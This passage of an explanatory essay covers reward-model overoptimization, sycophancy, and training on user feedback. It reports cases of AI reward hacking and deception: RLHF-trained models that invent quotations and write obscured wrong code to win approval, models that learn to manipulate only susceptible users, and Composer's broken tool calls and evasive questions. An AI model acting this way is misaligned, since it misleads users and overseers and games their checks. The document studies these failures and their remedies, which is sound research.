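| (b) Heavy-tailed, independent, same variance as interest | 10,000 | about 17 | 0.28 |
| (b) The same | 10 million | about 170 | 0.03 |
| (c) Normal, larger than interest and opposed to it | 16 | 2.50 | −0.62 |

**(a) Normal error.** The best of 16 draws from a normal distribution averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Appeal has variance 2, so its standard deviation is 1.41 and its expected gain is 2.50. Interest and error contribute equally to the variance, so on average each supplies half of the gain. Interest therefore rises by 1.25. Selecting on interest directly would raise it by 1.77.

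Half of the selection is wasted, but interest keeps rising as n grows. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this the benign form of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. As the threshold for appeal rises, the correlation between appeal and interest among the drafts above it shrinks towards zero, but their average interest still increases.

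**(b) Heavy-tailed error.** A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. The table uses a Student t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, rescaled to the same variance as interest. Such errors are occasionally enormous, and with enough drafts the winner nearly always has an enormous error and ordinary interest. Best-of-10,000 then helps the designer less than best-of-2 does in case (a), where the gain is 0.40.

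Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove the general result that, as the appeal threshold for accepting a draft rises without limit, the expected interest of accepted drafts returns to the base model's average. They assume that interest and error are independent, that interest has a finite average, and that the error is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. They also assume that the tail of interest is thinner than the tail of the error by more than a factor proportional to the threshold.

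A KL penalty does not prevent this. Kwa and colleagues show that if the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the base model, some generator can reach any given average reward at any given KL above zero. If one reply in a billion scores above 1,000, raising that share to one in a thousand adds about 1 or more to the average reward with a KL of 0.013 nats, compared with 0.19 for best-of-2. The other 999 in every thousand replies are as good or bad as before. The proof does not require independence.

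The result reverses when the error has a light tail. Expected interest grows without limit as the threshold rises if interest and error are independent, interest has no upper bound, and the error's tail falls off faster than any exponential. Kwa and colleagues prove a similar result for RLHF as the KL penalty weakens.

Real reward models seem closer to the light-tailed case. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model with an open reward model and found roughly normal scores. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores, but producing the highest-scoring one in 1% of replies would have required more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) also describes common open reward models as approximately light-tailed on ordinary prompts,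 so it creates heavy tails artificially to study them.

If errors are light-tailed, the fall in the gold score in 2022 needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors depend on quality, a possibility their light-tailed results rule out by assumption. They give an example in which the error is zero for very good and very bad replies, and normal with a large variance for middling ones. The reward model is unbiased at every level of quality, yet the highest scores go almost entirely to middling replies. They give the limit of expected interest as 0, the average. Direct calculation gives 1, the upper edge of the middling band, but the gain stops in either case.

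**(c) Appeal that conflicts with interest.** Drafts may reassure the designer by leaving out awkward facts that she needs in the dispute. If the error has a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of −0.75 with interest, the variance of appeal is 1 + 4 − 3 = 2, as in case (a), and the covariance between appeal and interest is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. Each unit gained in appeal therefore lowers interest by a quarter of a unit, and best-of-16 lowers interest by 0.62.

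For normal variables, training harder lowers interest only when the covariance between interest and error is negative and larger in magnitude than the variance of interest, which requires the error to vary more than interest does. A weaker negative covariance only slows the gain. The damage can be worse with heavy tails, and Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a dependent, heavy-tailed error under which interest falls to its minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, had already distinguished a weak form of the law, where further optimization is useless, from a strong form, where it is harmful.

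In case (c), even best-of-2 does harm. The experiments show a less obvious case, in which more appealing drafts are generally of more interest, but the most appealing ones are not. Suppose a draft's interest equals its rank in appeal, from 0 to 1, except that the most appealing 5% have an interest of 0. Best-of-n then yields an average interest of n/(n+1) × 0.95^(n+1), which is 0.45 for a single draft, 0.62 for n = 4, 0.39 for n = 16 and 0.04 for n = 64.

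### What the countermeasures achieve

The simplest remedy is to select less. Khalaf and colleagues find the best n by comparing learned scores with true scores on a sample of replies. They argue that, as n grows, the true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once, so it has at most one peak. They state this theorem for any bounded true reward, which is too broad, because quality that rises, falls and rises again along the ranking can make the true reward change direction several times. The method works in the common case where quality breaks down only once, near the top of the ranking.

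Khalaf and colleagues also tested soft best-of-n, which picks a reply at random with a bias towards high scores. A temperature setting controls the strength of that bias. When the learned reward was wrong only about the top 5% of 60,000 replies, a well-chosen temperature improved the true reward by about 10% over ordinary best-of-n once n reached roughly 50. Choosing the temperature requires some true judgments, which may be scarce. In robot control with 75 candidate actions, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a modest improvement, but no single setting was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations under every type of error.

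A more targeted approach is to lower the scores of unusual replies. *From Curiosity to Caution* does this by training a small predictor to match the reward model's internal features on typical replies and penalizing replies that fall outside that range. In its GSM8k experiment, accuracy kept improving as n increased.

Averaging several reward models has good theoretical support but mixed results in practice. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the shortfall caused by reward errors shrinks with the square root of the number of models averaged. But averaging cannot remove errors that the models share. *Helping or Herding?* (2023), which used human preference data, found several kinds of reward hacking that ensembles did not prevent. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a panel of evaluators made the reward smoother, but late in training the reward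 kept rising while accuracy on mathematics problems fell.

Collecting new comparisons on the trained generator's own output directly addresses the extrapolation problem, because raters then see the replies that the reward model scores wrongly. Under the 2022 curve, the benefit should grow with the logarithm of the number of rounds. In simulations with a gold model, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that over-optimization decreased from round to round, but the improvements began to level off after three.

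### When past selection serves the person choosing

Training multiplies each reply's probability under the base model by some factor, and these factors average 1. It follows that:

change in interest = covariance, over the base model's replies, between interest and that factor

Training on learned preferences helps people when the replies it makes more probable are, on average, better for them than the replies it makes less probable. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove this for the RLHF optimum, but the same algebra works for any method that reweights the base model's replies, including best-of-n. Even a crude ranking of replies can meet this condition.

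Optimizing a proxy is therefore not necessarily harmful. In case (a), more selection always helps, even though half of the variation in the score is noise. In case (b), where the error is independent and heavy-tailed, the designer just ends up back where the base model would have left her. Interest can fall below that level only if whatever raises the score comes at the expense of what she needs, either throughout the ranking or among the top replies.

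Developers can make the favourable case more likely by keeping the KL in proportion to their preference data, capping extreme scores or using ranks, and gathering new judgments as the generator changes. In principle, they can also estimate the covariance before training by having people judge a sample of the base model's replies. But strong selection gives the largest factors to the rarest replies, which a small sample can easily miss. In the three-reply example, a sample of 30 would miss the bad reply more than half the time.

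## Does training on approval make answers better or only more convincing?

Gao and colleagues found that true quality rose and then fell, but they used a reward model in place of people, so we can't tell from their results whether people would notice the fall and reject the bad drafts. Wen and colleagues tested this by training generators on learned rewards and then paying people to judge the answers.

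### Approval without correctness

Both tasks had known right answers. The reading task used QuALITY, a dataset of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. The generator picked one of two answers and argued for it. The programming task used APPS, a set of algorithmic problems with an average of 34 tests each, and a program counted as correct only if it passed every test. The generators were open models with 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming, which had first learned to imitate good solutions.

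For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. One was general and trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts. The other was specific to the task and trained on earlier human judgments of similar answers and arguments. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests. This imitates human evaluators, who checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests in a pilot study. The two-test reward agreed with human judgments almost as well as two people agreed with each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

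The judges were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question and could see the passage, and 10 students with Python experience, who had ten minutes and could run their own tests. They earned more for correct judgments and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers that judges accepted |
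|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions the generator got wrong both before and after training, so the rise there means the wrong answers became more persuasive. With the task-specific reward, the judges did worse than chance.

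Carelessness doesn't explain the judges' increased errors. On the reading task, they used the full three minutes in both conditions, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's answers (558 seconds against 540). Depending on the set-up, between 71% and 90% of individual judges made more errors on the trained model's answers.

Wen and colleagues also trained generators on true correctness, as a check on their method. Correctness improved, while approval rose only slightly or fell. Inspection showed that the generators' arguments were often unconvincing and left judges unsure, because the reward had depended only on the answer. So correctness and approval can each improve without the other.

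### How the wrong answers persuaded

Before training, the reading model often defended wrong answers badly, inventing irrelevant evidence or starting with an argument for one option and ending with an argument for the other. After training, it argued consistently for one answer. In one example, it supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with invented quotations full of economic statistics, and the judge cited the statistics as the reason for agreeing. It also picked out real sentences from the passage that seemed to support the wrong option, and its reasoning errors became harder to spot.

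After training, the programming model wrote wrong programs that passed all three to five tests a judge typically thought of, whereas its earlier wrong programs usually failed the judge's first test. Its code had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so judges gave up reading it and relied on their tests. The model also avoided the careless edge-case errors that judges look for first. One of its programs convinced a judge despite passing only 27% of the full test set. The program it wrote for the same problem before training passed 58%, but its clear layout let the judge find the mistake.

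Automatic detection did not help much either. A probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, had almost perfectly identified bad code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it. On these programs, the same kind of probe did little better than chance.

### A flaw in the reading experiment

The experiment's limits include small models, tight time limits and a crude reward for code. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, who tried to build on the experiment, report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the reward models in the reading task never received the passage. Their input was a question, two options and an argument, so their scores could reflect little except how the argument sounded. The generator received only about the first 480 tokens of each passage. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o to check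 these shortened passages, and it judged that 86–88% lacked the information needed to answer.

A generator in that position can hardly learn to be correct, so the only way left to raise its reward is to be persuasive. In the previous section's terms, the covariance between learned reward and correctness was close to zero from the start.

Chandna and colleagues reran the reading task with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had the generator reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed at about 50%. When they removed the full passages but kept the other changes, accuracy ended near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original pattern also depended on the older model or its prompt.

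Wen and colleagues replied that the missing passage was part of the design, because real raters don't have time to check a long text either. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentions it. The reply is partly convincing as a description of hurried rating, but it means the experiment studies raters who can't check, while much preference data comes from raters who can.

Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun the human study, the task-specific reward or the programming task, so their critique leaves part of the finding in place. They found that about a third of the programming problems were too long for the generator's input, and they suspect that a cap on output length encouraged dense code. But people in the original study still accepted more wrong answers after the generator was trained, even though they could consult the passage or run tests. It is unknown how often an ordinary,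 well-run RLHF process would have that effect.

### Raters who see part of the work

The missing passage is one case of a general problem that *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyzes mathematically. In its examples, a system installs software and the rater sees only the output. If a graphics driver fails to install, the system can report the error or hide it. A rater who sees no output has to guess what happened.

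For illustration, suppose a working installation is worth 1 to the rater and a failed one is worth 0. If the rater sees no output and thinks there is a 30% chance that the system hid an error, silence is worth 0.7. A system whose installation failed therefore gets 0 for reporting the error and 0.7 for hiding it. Hiding the error scores higher unless the rater is certain that silence means failure.

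The same suspicion also distorts honest work, because a quiet success scores only 0.7. If detailed logging lowers the score by 0.1 through clutter and delay, a logged success scores 0.9. Training then favours logging, although a rater who could see everything would prefer the quiet version, at 1. *When Your AIs Deceive You* calls the hiding "deceptive inflation" and the wasteful display "overjustification". Both can happen even when the rater is careful and wants the right thing.

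The paper compares ordinary RLHF, which wrongly assumes that the rater saw everything, with a version that models what the rater could see. The second version needs an accurate account of the rater's beliefs, such as the 30% above, and developers seldom have one.

### What people reward when they choose

Raters sometimes prefer the wrong answer even when they see everything. The best-studied case is sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all since superseded. The assistants praised a text more when the user claimed to like it, and they often dropped correct answers when the user asked "Are you sure?". Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user hinted at a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

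To see whether people had rewarded replies that agree with the user, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's public helpfulness data and had GPT-4 label each pair of replies on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. A statistical model predicted the raters' choices from these labels with 71% accuracy. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, but truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed that chance by more than about 6 percentage points.

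Sharma and colleagues then compared replies to 266 common misconceptions. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored a persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers without internet access also preferred explained corrections overall, but less reliably on the hard cases. The sycophantic replies were unusually strong because the researchers had a model generate them and kept the best of 4,096.

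Simple counts of agreement include replies that rightly endorse a true belief. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore count only inappropriate agreement, where the reply endorses something that called for correction or doubt. In three public datasets, they measured how much more often the preferred reply was the more agreeable one. The margin was 10.6 points in the Anthropic data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which collects judgments from people in five countries. Ties were more common than wins for either the preferred or the rejected reply, and much of the margin came from cases where agreeing was right.

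The more worrying exceptions are cases where a user made an invalid claim about morality or a personal conflict. Chatbot Arena voters then favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points. The margin was 3.4 points in the Anthropic data, while in Community Alignment the less agreeable reply led by 2.3 points. Chatbot Arena voters write the prompts themselves, so the invalid claim is often their own.

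### How training enlarges a small preference

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze the effect of optimizing for such preferences. Their central result is the covariance identity from the previous section, with agreement in place of interest. Training makes a generator more sycophantic when replies that endorse a user's false belief gain more weight, on average, than replies that correct it.

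Suppose the designer's email to the assistant claims that the client accepted the new deadline, and the correspondence she pasted in shows that he didn't. The base model goes along with her claim in a share p of its replies. Let A be the average of e^(r/β) over the replies that go along and C the same average over those that correct her, where r is the learned reward and β the strength of the KL penalty. After RLHF the share becomes:

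p × A / (p × A + (1 − p) × C)

If p is 20%, β is 1 and the reward model scores going along 1 point higher than correction, the share of answers that go along with her rises to 40%. If it scores correction 1 point higher, the share falls to 8%. If the base model almost always corrects her, with p at 1%, a 1-point advantage for going along raises the share only to 2.7%.

Whether training increases or reduces sycophancy can also depend on how strong the training is. Suppose every correcting reply scores 1, while 95% of the agreeing replies score 0 and the other 5% score 5. Correcting replies have the higher average score, and light training (β at 4) lowers the share of agreeing replies from 20% to 18%. Strong training (β at 1) raises it to 43%, because it greatly increases the probability of the few agreeing replies that score 5. A developer who tested only a lightly trained version would conclude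 that the reward model discouraged sycophancy.

Shapira and colleagues measured the effect on factual questions where the user hinted at a wrong answer. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each question and scored them with public reward models. On 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. As n grew, best-of-n sampling made replies more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest.

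They suggest, but have not tested, that part of the problem comes from people rating answers to their own questions, since someone who holds a false belief will tend to prefer a reply that agrees with it. The Chatbot Arena figures fit this idea, although the three datasets also differ in their raters, instructions and topics.

Shapira and colleagues propose penalizing replies that endorse a false belief by β × log(A/C). In the 40% example, the penalty is exactly 1 point and the share stays at 20%. They prove that this is the smallest change to the RLHF result that prevents an increase, but they did not train a model with it. The penalty requires a detector that can tell endorsement from neutral phrasing, and training hard against a detector can teach the generator to exploit the detector's mistakes.

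### Preference training is one source among several

None of this shows that preference training causes most of the sycophancy in current models. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters whose developers have published a copy from each stage of training. The three tests measured whether a model abandons correct answers under pressure, echoes the user's opinions, and flatters the user in personal matters.

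In nine comparisons of models just before and after preference training, sycophancy rose in four, fell in four and stayed the same in one. The rises averaged 4.2 points, and the average change across all nine was close to zero. The models were already highly sycophantic before preference training. On the test of personal matters, for example, SmolLM3's sycophancy rose from 41% after pre-training to 77% after instruction fine-tuning, then fell to 74% after preference training.

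Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of instruction data matters more than raters' preferences. But their models are small, and their direct preference methods may change a model less than the reinforcement learning used for commercial assistants. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was sycophantic before its reinforcement learning began, and that some forms of sycophancy grew during that training.

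Sycophancy can also appear without further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching profile of the user just before the question and found that inappropriate agreement rose by 7 points on average across 14 models.

Preference training also has substantial benefits. Sharma and colleagues cite earlier work in which it improved answers by human ratings, but people may rate answers highly because they are convincing. The rerun of the reading task is better evidence because it used an answer key, and a reward model trained on ordinary preferences raised accuracy by 23 points. Best-of-32 sampling with the Claude 2 reward model made an earlier Claude model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answers and mistaken attributions. SmolLM3 gave in to pressure less often after every stage of training, from 66% of the time at the start to 43% at the end.

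Developers can also target sycophancy directly. Sharma and colleagues placed a request for truthful answers at the start of each conversation that the Claude 2 reward model scored, and its selections became consistently less sycophantic. Other researchers have fine-tuned models on synthetic examples of respectful disagreement or subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward. These methods reduced sycophancy in experiments, so how sycophantic a model is depends partly on how much effort its developers put into fixing the problem.

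### Feedback from the users themselves

Paid raters judge answers to other people's questions and have no stake in those answers. Companies can instead train on reactions from their own users, such as a thumbs-up, and the evidence against this kind of training is stronger. Chandna and colleagues doubt the reading experiment, but they accept that training on user reactions has produced misleading behaviour in real products. The best-known example is OpenAI's GPT-4o update of 2025, which the company withdrew.

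*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) describes training models by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users in everyday situations. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users. When only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else.

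A rough calculation shows why training would produce this strategy. Suppose manipulation raises the thumbs-up rate from 50% to 90% among the susceptible 2% of users and lowers it to 10% among everyone else. Manipulating everybody cuts the overall rate to about 12%, while manipulating only the susceptible raises it to 50.8%, so training rewards telling the two groups apart. The gain is only 0.8 percentage points, and someone who read 100 randomly chosen conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing no susceptible users.

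Simulated users may be easier to manipulate or recognize than real ones, so the experiment doesn't show how common such targeting is. But it does show that a model can get a good average rating while seriously harming a few people.

### Which steps of the argument hold up

Wen and colleagues' study supports the claim that training moves a generator toward what people choose. Judges approved more answers in all three setups, although none of the rewards came from those judges. The results don't affect the claim that this movement is optimization, since a generator that learns to persuade has been optimized as much as one that learns to be right.

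It is harder to argue that people supplied the standard. A reward model that is not given the passage applies a standard that no careful reader would endorse, and much of the agreeableness in open models comes from instruction data that developers selected. AI judges complicate the claim further. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI judge write scoring rules from values such as empathy and supportiveness. A small model trained on rules that stressed those values agreed inappropriately about 3 points more often than one trained on rules that played them down.

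The final step, from past choices to human direction, is strongest where raters could check what they were judging. Raters who had the passage and enough time passed some of their own judgment on to the generator. When raters had to guess, or were rating replies that flattered them, the generator learned what wins approval from people in that position. The designer may be in the same position when she reads her four drafts.

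## What happened when products trained on their own users' reactions?

Two companies, Cursor and OpenAI, have described in some detail how they trained live products on what users did with the output. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trained an autocomplete feature and a coding agent this way. OpenAI trained an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Most of the figures are self-reported and use measures the companies chose, and outsiders cannot easily check them. Cursor's two products improved by those figures, but OpenAI withdrew its update within days.

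### Cursor Tab and the value of silence

Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit. Whenever she types a character or moves the cursor, the model may show a suggestion, which she can accept by pressing Tab or ignore by continuing to work. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, reports over 400 million requests a day, so Cursor collects a large amount of preference data.

Unwanted suggestions break a programmer's concentration, and sometimes no model can predict from the code so far what she will do next. Tab therefore has to learn when to show nothing. GitHub Copilot, a rival product, used a separate filter for this, according to a 2022 analysis that Jain cites. The filter computed a score from 11 facts, such as the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot showed nothing if the score fell below 15%. Cursor instead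 trained the Tab model itself to stop producing suggestions that people would reject, which built the selection into the model rather than leaving it to a filter at the moment of use.

Jain explains the reward with a simplified version. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and silence earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it has this expected reward:

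0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

The result is positive only when p is above 25%, so a model that maximizes this reward makes no suggestion when p is lower. For any other threshold t, the reward is 1 − t for an acceptance and −t for a rejection. The reward Cursor actually uses also depends on a suggestion's size and on the chance to jump to another place in the code and suggest more there.

Programmers determine p by accepting or ignoring suggestions, but Cursor sets the threshold. By setting it at 25%, the company decided on programmers' behalf that one accepted suggestion makes up for the interruption of three rejected ones.

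Cursor trains its model with policy gradient, a form of reinforcement learning that is valid only for actions drawn from the current model. After each update the existing data come from an older model, so Cursor has to release the new checkpoint (a saved version of the model) to users and collect new reactions, a cycle that takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Fresh data on the generator's own output are a known remedy for over-optimization, and Cursor can apply it a dozen times a day.

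The model that came out of this became the default in September 2025. Jain reports that it makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and has a 28% higher accept rate. If the 28% is a relative increase and the two models faced similar traffic, programmers accept about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and ignore fewer. Cursor does not publish the starting rate, but suppose it was 30%. Then programmers accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model and ignored 70. In the same situations, the new model would make 79 suggestions, of which programmers would accept about 30 and ignore 49. The simplified reward would roughly double, from 5 to 10.6, even though programmers would accept almost the same number of suggestions.

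Fewer interruptions are a benefit, but an accept rate does not show whether the accepted code was correct, whether the programmer kept it, or whether she finished sooner. A model can also raise its accept rate by offering only obvious suggestions. Under the simplified reward, a closing bracket that people accept 95% of the time earns 0.70 on average, while a useful twenty-line function that they accept 20% of the time earns −0.05 and never appears. Counting a suggestion's size in the reward should reduce this problem, but Cursor does not say by how much.

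When Tab shows nothing, Cursor also cannot see whether the programmer would have welcomed a suggestion, so its data make it easier to detect too many suggestions than too few.

### Composer and its two exploits

Composer is the model behind Cursor's coding agent, which takes a request in ordinary language, then reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor extended live training to Composer. Developers usually train coding agents in simulated environments, where the computer is fairly easy to reproduce but the person overseeing the agent is hard to reproduce. Training on real sessions removes the need to simulate that person.

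In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens of interaction with the current checkpoint, turns users' responses into rewards and adjusts the model's weights. The new checkpoint must pass tests, including the company's own CursorBench, before it goes live. The cycle takes about five hours. Jackson and colleagues say that the signal is noisy even with data this fresh, and that stale data would make over-optimization more likely.

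Cursor ran A/B tests on Composer 1.5, giving some users the new version and others the old. With the new version, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and replies came 10.3% faster. If these are relative changes and 80% of edits survived with the old version, about 82% would survive with the new one. Cursor publishes no base rates, sample sizes or margins of error. The faster replies may explain some of the drop in dissatisfied messages.

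Whether an edit survives is a better measure than whether the programmer pressed a key, because by then the programmer has had time to run the code. Cursor's engineers found two ways that a model can still exploit this measure.

The first exploit involved tool calls, the commands by which Composer reads a file or runs a program. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. If success earns 1, failure earns −1, and Composer has a 30% chance of completing a task, an honest attempt has an expected reward of −0.4, while a discarded example effectively earns 0. Training then makes the honest attempt less likely without penalizing the broken call, so broken calls become more common on tasks where Composer is likely to fail. Jackson and colleagues describe the calls as deliberate, though this mechanism would produce them without any intention. Cursor fixed the problem by counting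 broken calls as failures.

Tab also earns 0 when it makes no suggestion, and that incentive is useful because the programmer keeps typing. But when a programmer asks an agent for a change and gets a broken command, they have lost time and still don't have the change.

The second exploit was harder to spot. Part of the reward came from the edits Composer made, so code it never wrote could not lower its reward. Composer began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Cursor wanted it to ask when a request was ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward formula, Composer was never penalized for asking when the request was clear. The rate of editing would have collapsed, but Cursor's staff saw it falling and changed the reward to stabilize it.

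Neither headline measure would have clearly revealed the problem. If an agent attempts only safe edits, more of them survive, and a question probably provokes fewer complaints than a bad edit. Cursor noticed because it also tracked how often Composer made edits.

Jackson and colleagues concede that live training gives a model more to exploit, since every step from data collection to reward calculation can contain a flaw. But they argue that cheating is harder to get away with than in a simulation, where a model that cheats gets a higher score and no user is there to object. Real users want their work done and complain when it isn't, so each attempted exploit "essentially becomes a bug report". They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must improve the model.

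That last claim is true by definition, but it assumes away the difficulty, since both exploits arose where the reward did not capture what users wanted. Users' objections were not enough to stop the exploits either. Cursor was discarding examples with broken tool calls, so users' annoyance at them never reached the training data. In the other case, the company credits its own monitoring with catching the exploit. Real users can expose a bad output only if their reactions enter the training signal or somebody looks for the problem.

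Cursor reports that training the later Composer 2.5 on synthetic tasks at large scale also caused unexpected reward hacking. In one type of task, an agent removes a feature from a working codebase and Composer has to rebuild it, with automatic tests as the reward. The tests are an objective check, but no customer is waiting for the feature, so nobody complains if a shortcut passes them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

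OpenAI trains its chat models with several reward signals, covering correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers, and the relative weights of these signals shape the result. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that an update to GPT-4o, which the company finished rolling out on 25 April, added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

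An invented example shows how harmless changes can add up this way. Suppose a flattering reply scores 1 point below a candid one on the primary signal and 2 points above it on the thumbs signal. If the thumbs signal has a weight w and the primary signal has the rest, the flattering reply's advantage is:

2w − (1 − w) = 3w − 1

Preference training reduces flattery when the weight w is below a third. Suppose the base model flatters in 20% of its replies and β, the strength of the KL penalty, is 0.25. Setting w to 0.2 cuts the share to 5%. Raising w to 0.3 brings it to 14%, still below the base model's share, and raising it to 0.4 brings it to 36%. A developer who started at 0.2 and tested either 0.1 increase alone would see a model that flatters less than the base model.

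Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, was surprised that OpenAI had apparently not used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings this way before, since it had collected them for years. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes this kind of user feedback as a normal part of training, so what was new in April may have been the separate reward signal and the weight it was given.

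OpenAI's checks before launch were mostly positive. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. They covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, but none measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the update in an A/B test and liked it. That test relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. These were much the same reactions that training had just rewarded, so the test could hardly have shown that they were a poor guide.

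Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. The company launched it anyway because the signals from users were good, and later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI said that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) heard a different account when they interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. Three employees said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel specifically to discuss the update's sycophancy. Four employees said the version had won its A/B test partly because users were more likely to return to it daily.

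Users complained soon after the update reached everyone. When one mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, the model said it had potential. OpenAI says the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Late on 27 April the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about a day.

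The rollback did not restore a neutral model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which it kept because of its gains in mathematics, science and coding. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had said that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic. The March version lacked the reward based on users' thumbs ratings that OpenAI added in April, so that reward cannot account for everything users experienced in the following months.

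A good average in the A/B test could also hide serious harm to a few people, as it could with Williams and Carroll's simulated users. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a test with 10,000 people would include about seven such users.

### What OpenAI changed, and whether it worked

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems such as sycophancy and deception as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and let some volunteers try updates early. In August, *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) said that the company had changed how it uses feedback and was working on measures of long-term usefulness, but gave no details.

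The clearest technical change came with GPT-5 the same month. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company scored replies for sycophancy on conversations resembling real traffic and used the score as a reward in training. On OpenAI's offline test, where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052. In early A/B tests on live traffic, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI does not explain how much the scorer used in testing differed from the one used in training. If the two were similar, part of the improvement could come from fitting the model to the scorer, and outside tests deserve more weight.

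Several outside tests had similar results. Spiral-Bench tests how models respond to an impressionable simulated user over 30 conversations. GPT-5 scored more than 86 points and ranked near the top, according to The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking*. In 2026 the nonprofit Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that leading models had become far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly or reinforce delusions, though most would still help with farewell notes when the user's distress should have been apparent. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, citing an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report, adds that Transluce found GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, less likely to feed delusional beliefs or unhealthy dependence. By then OpenAI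 had retired GPT-4o.

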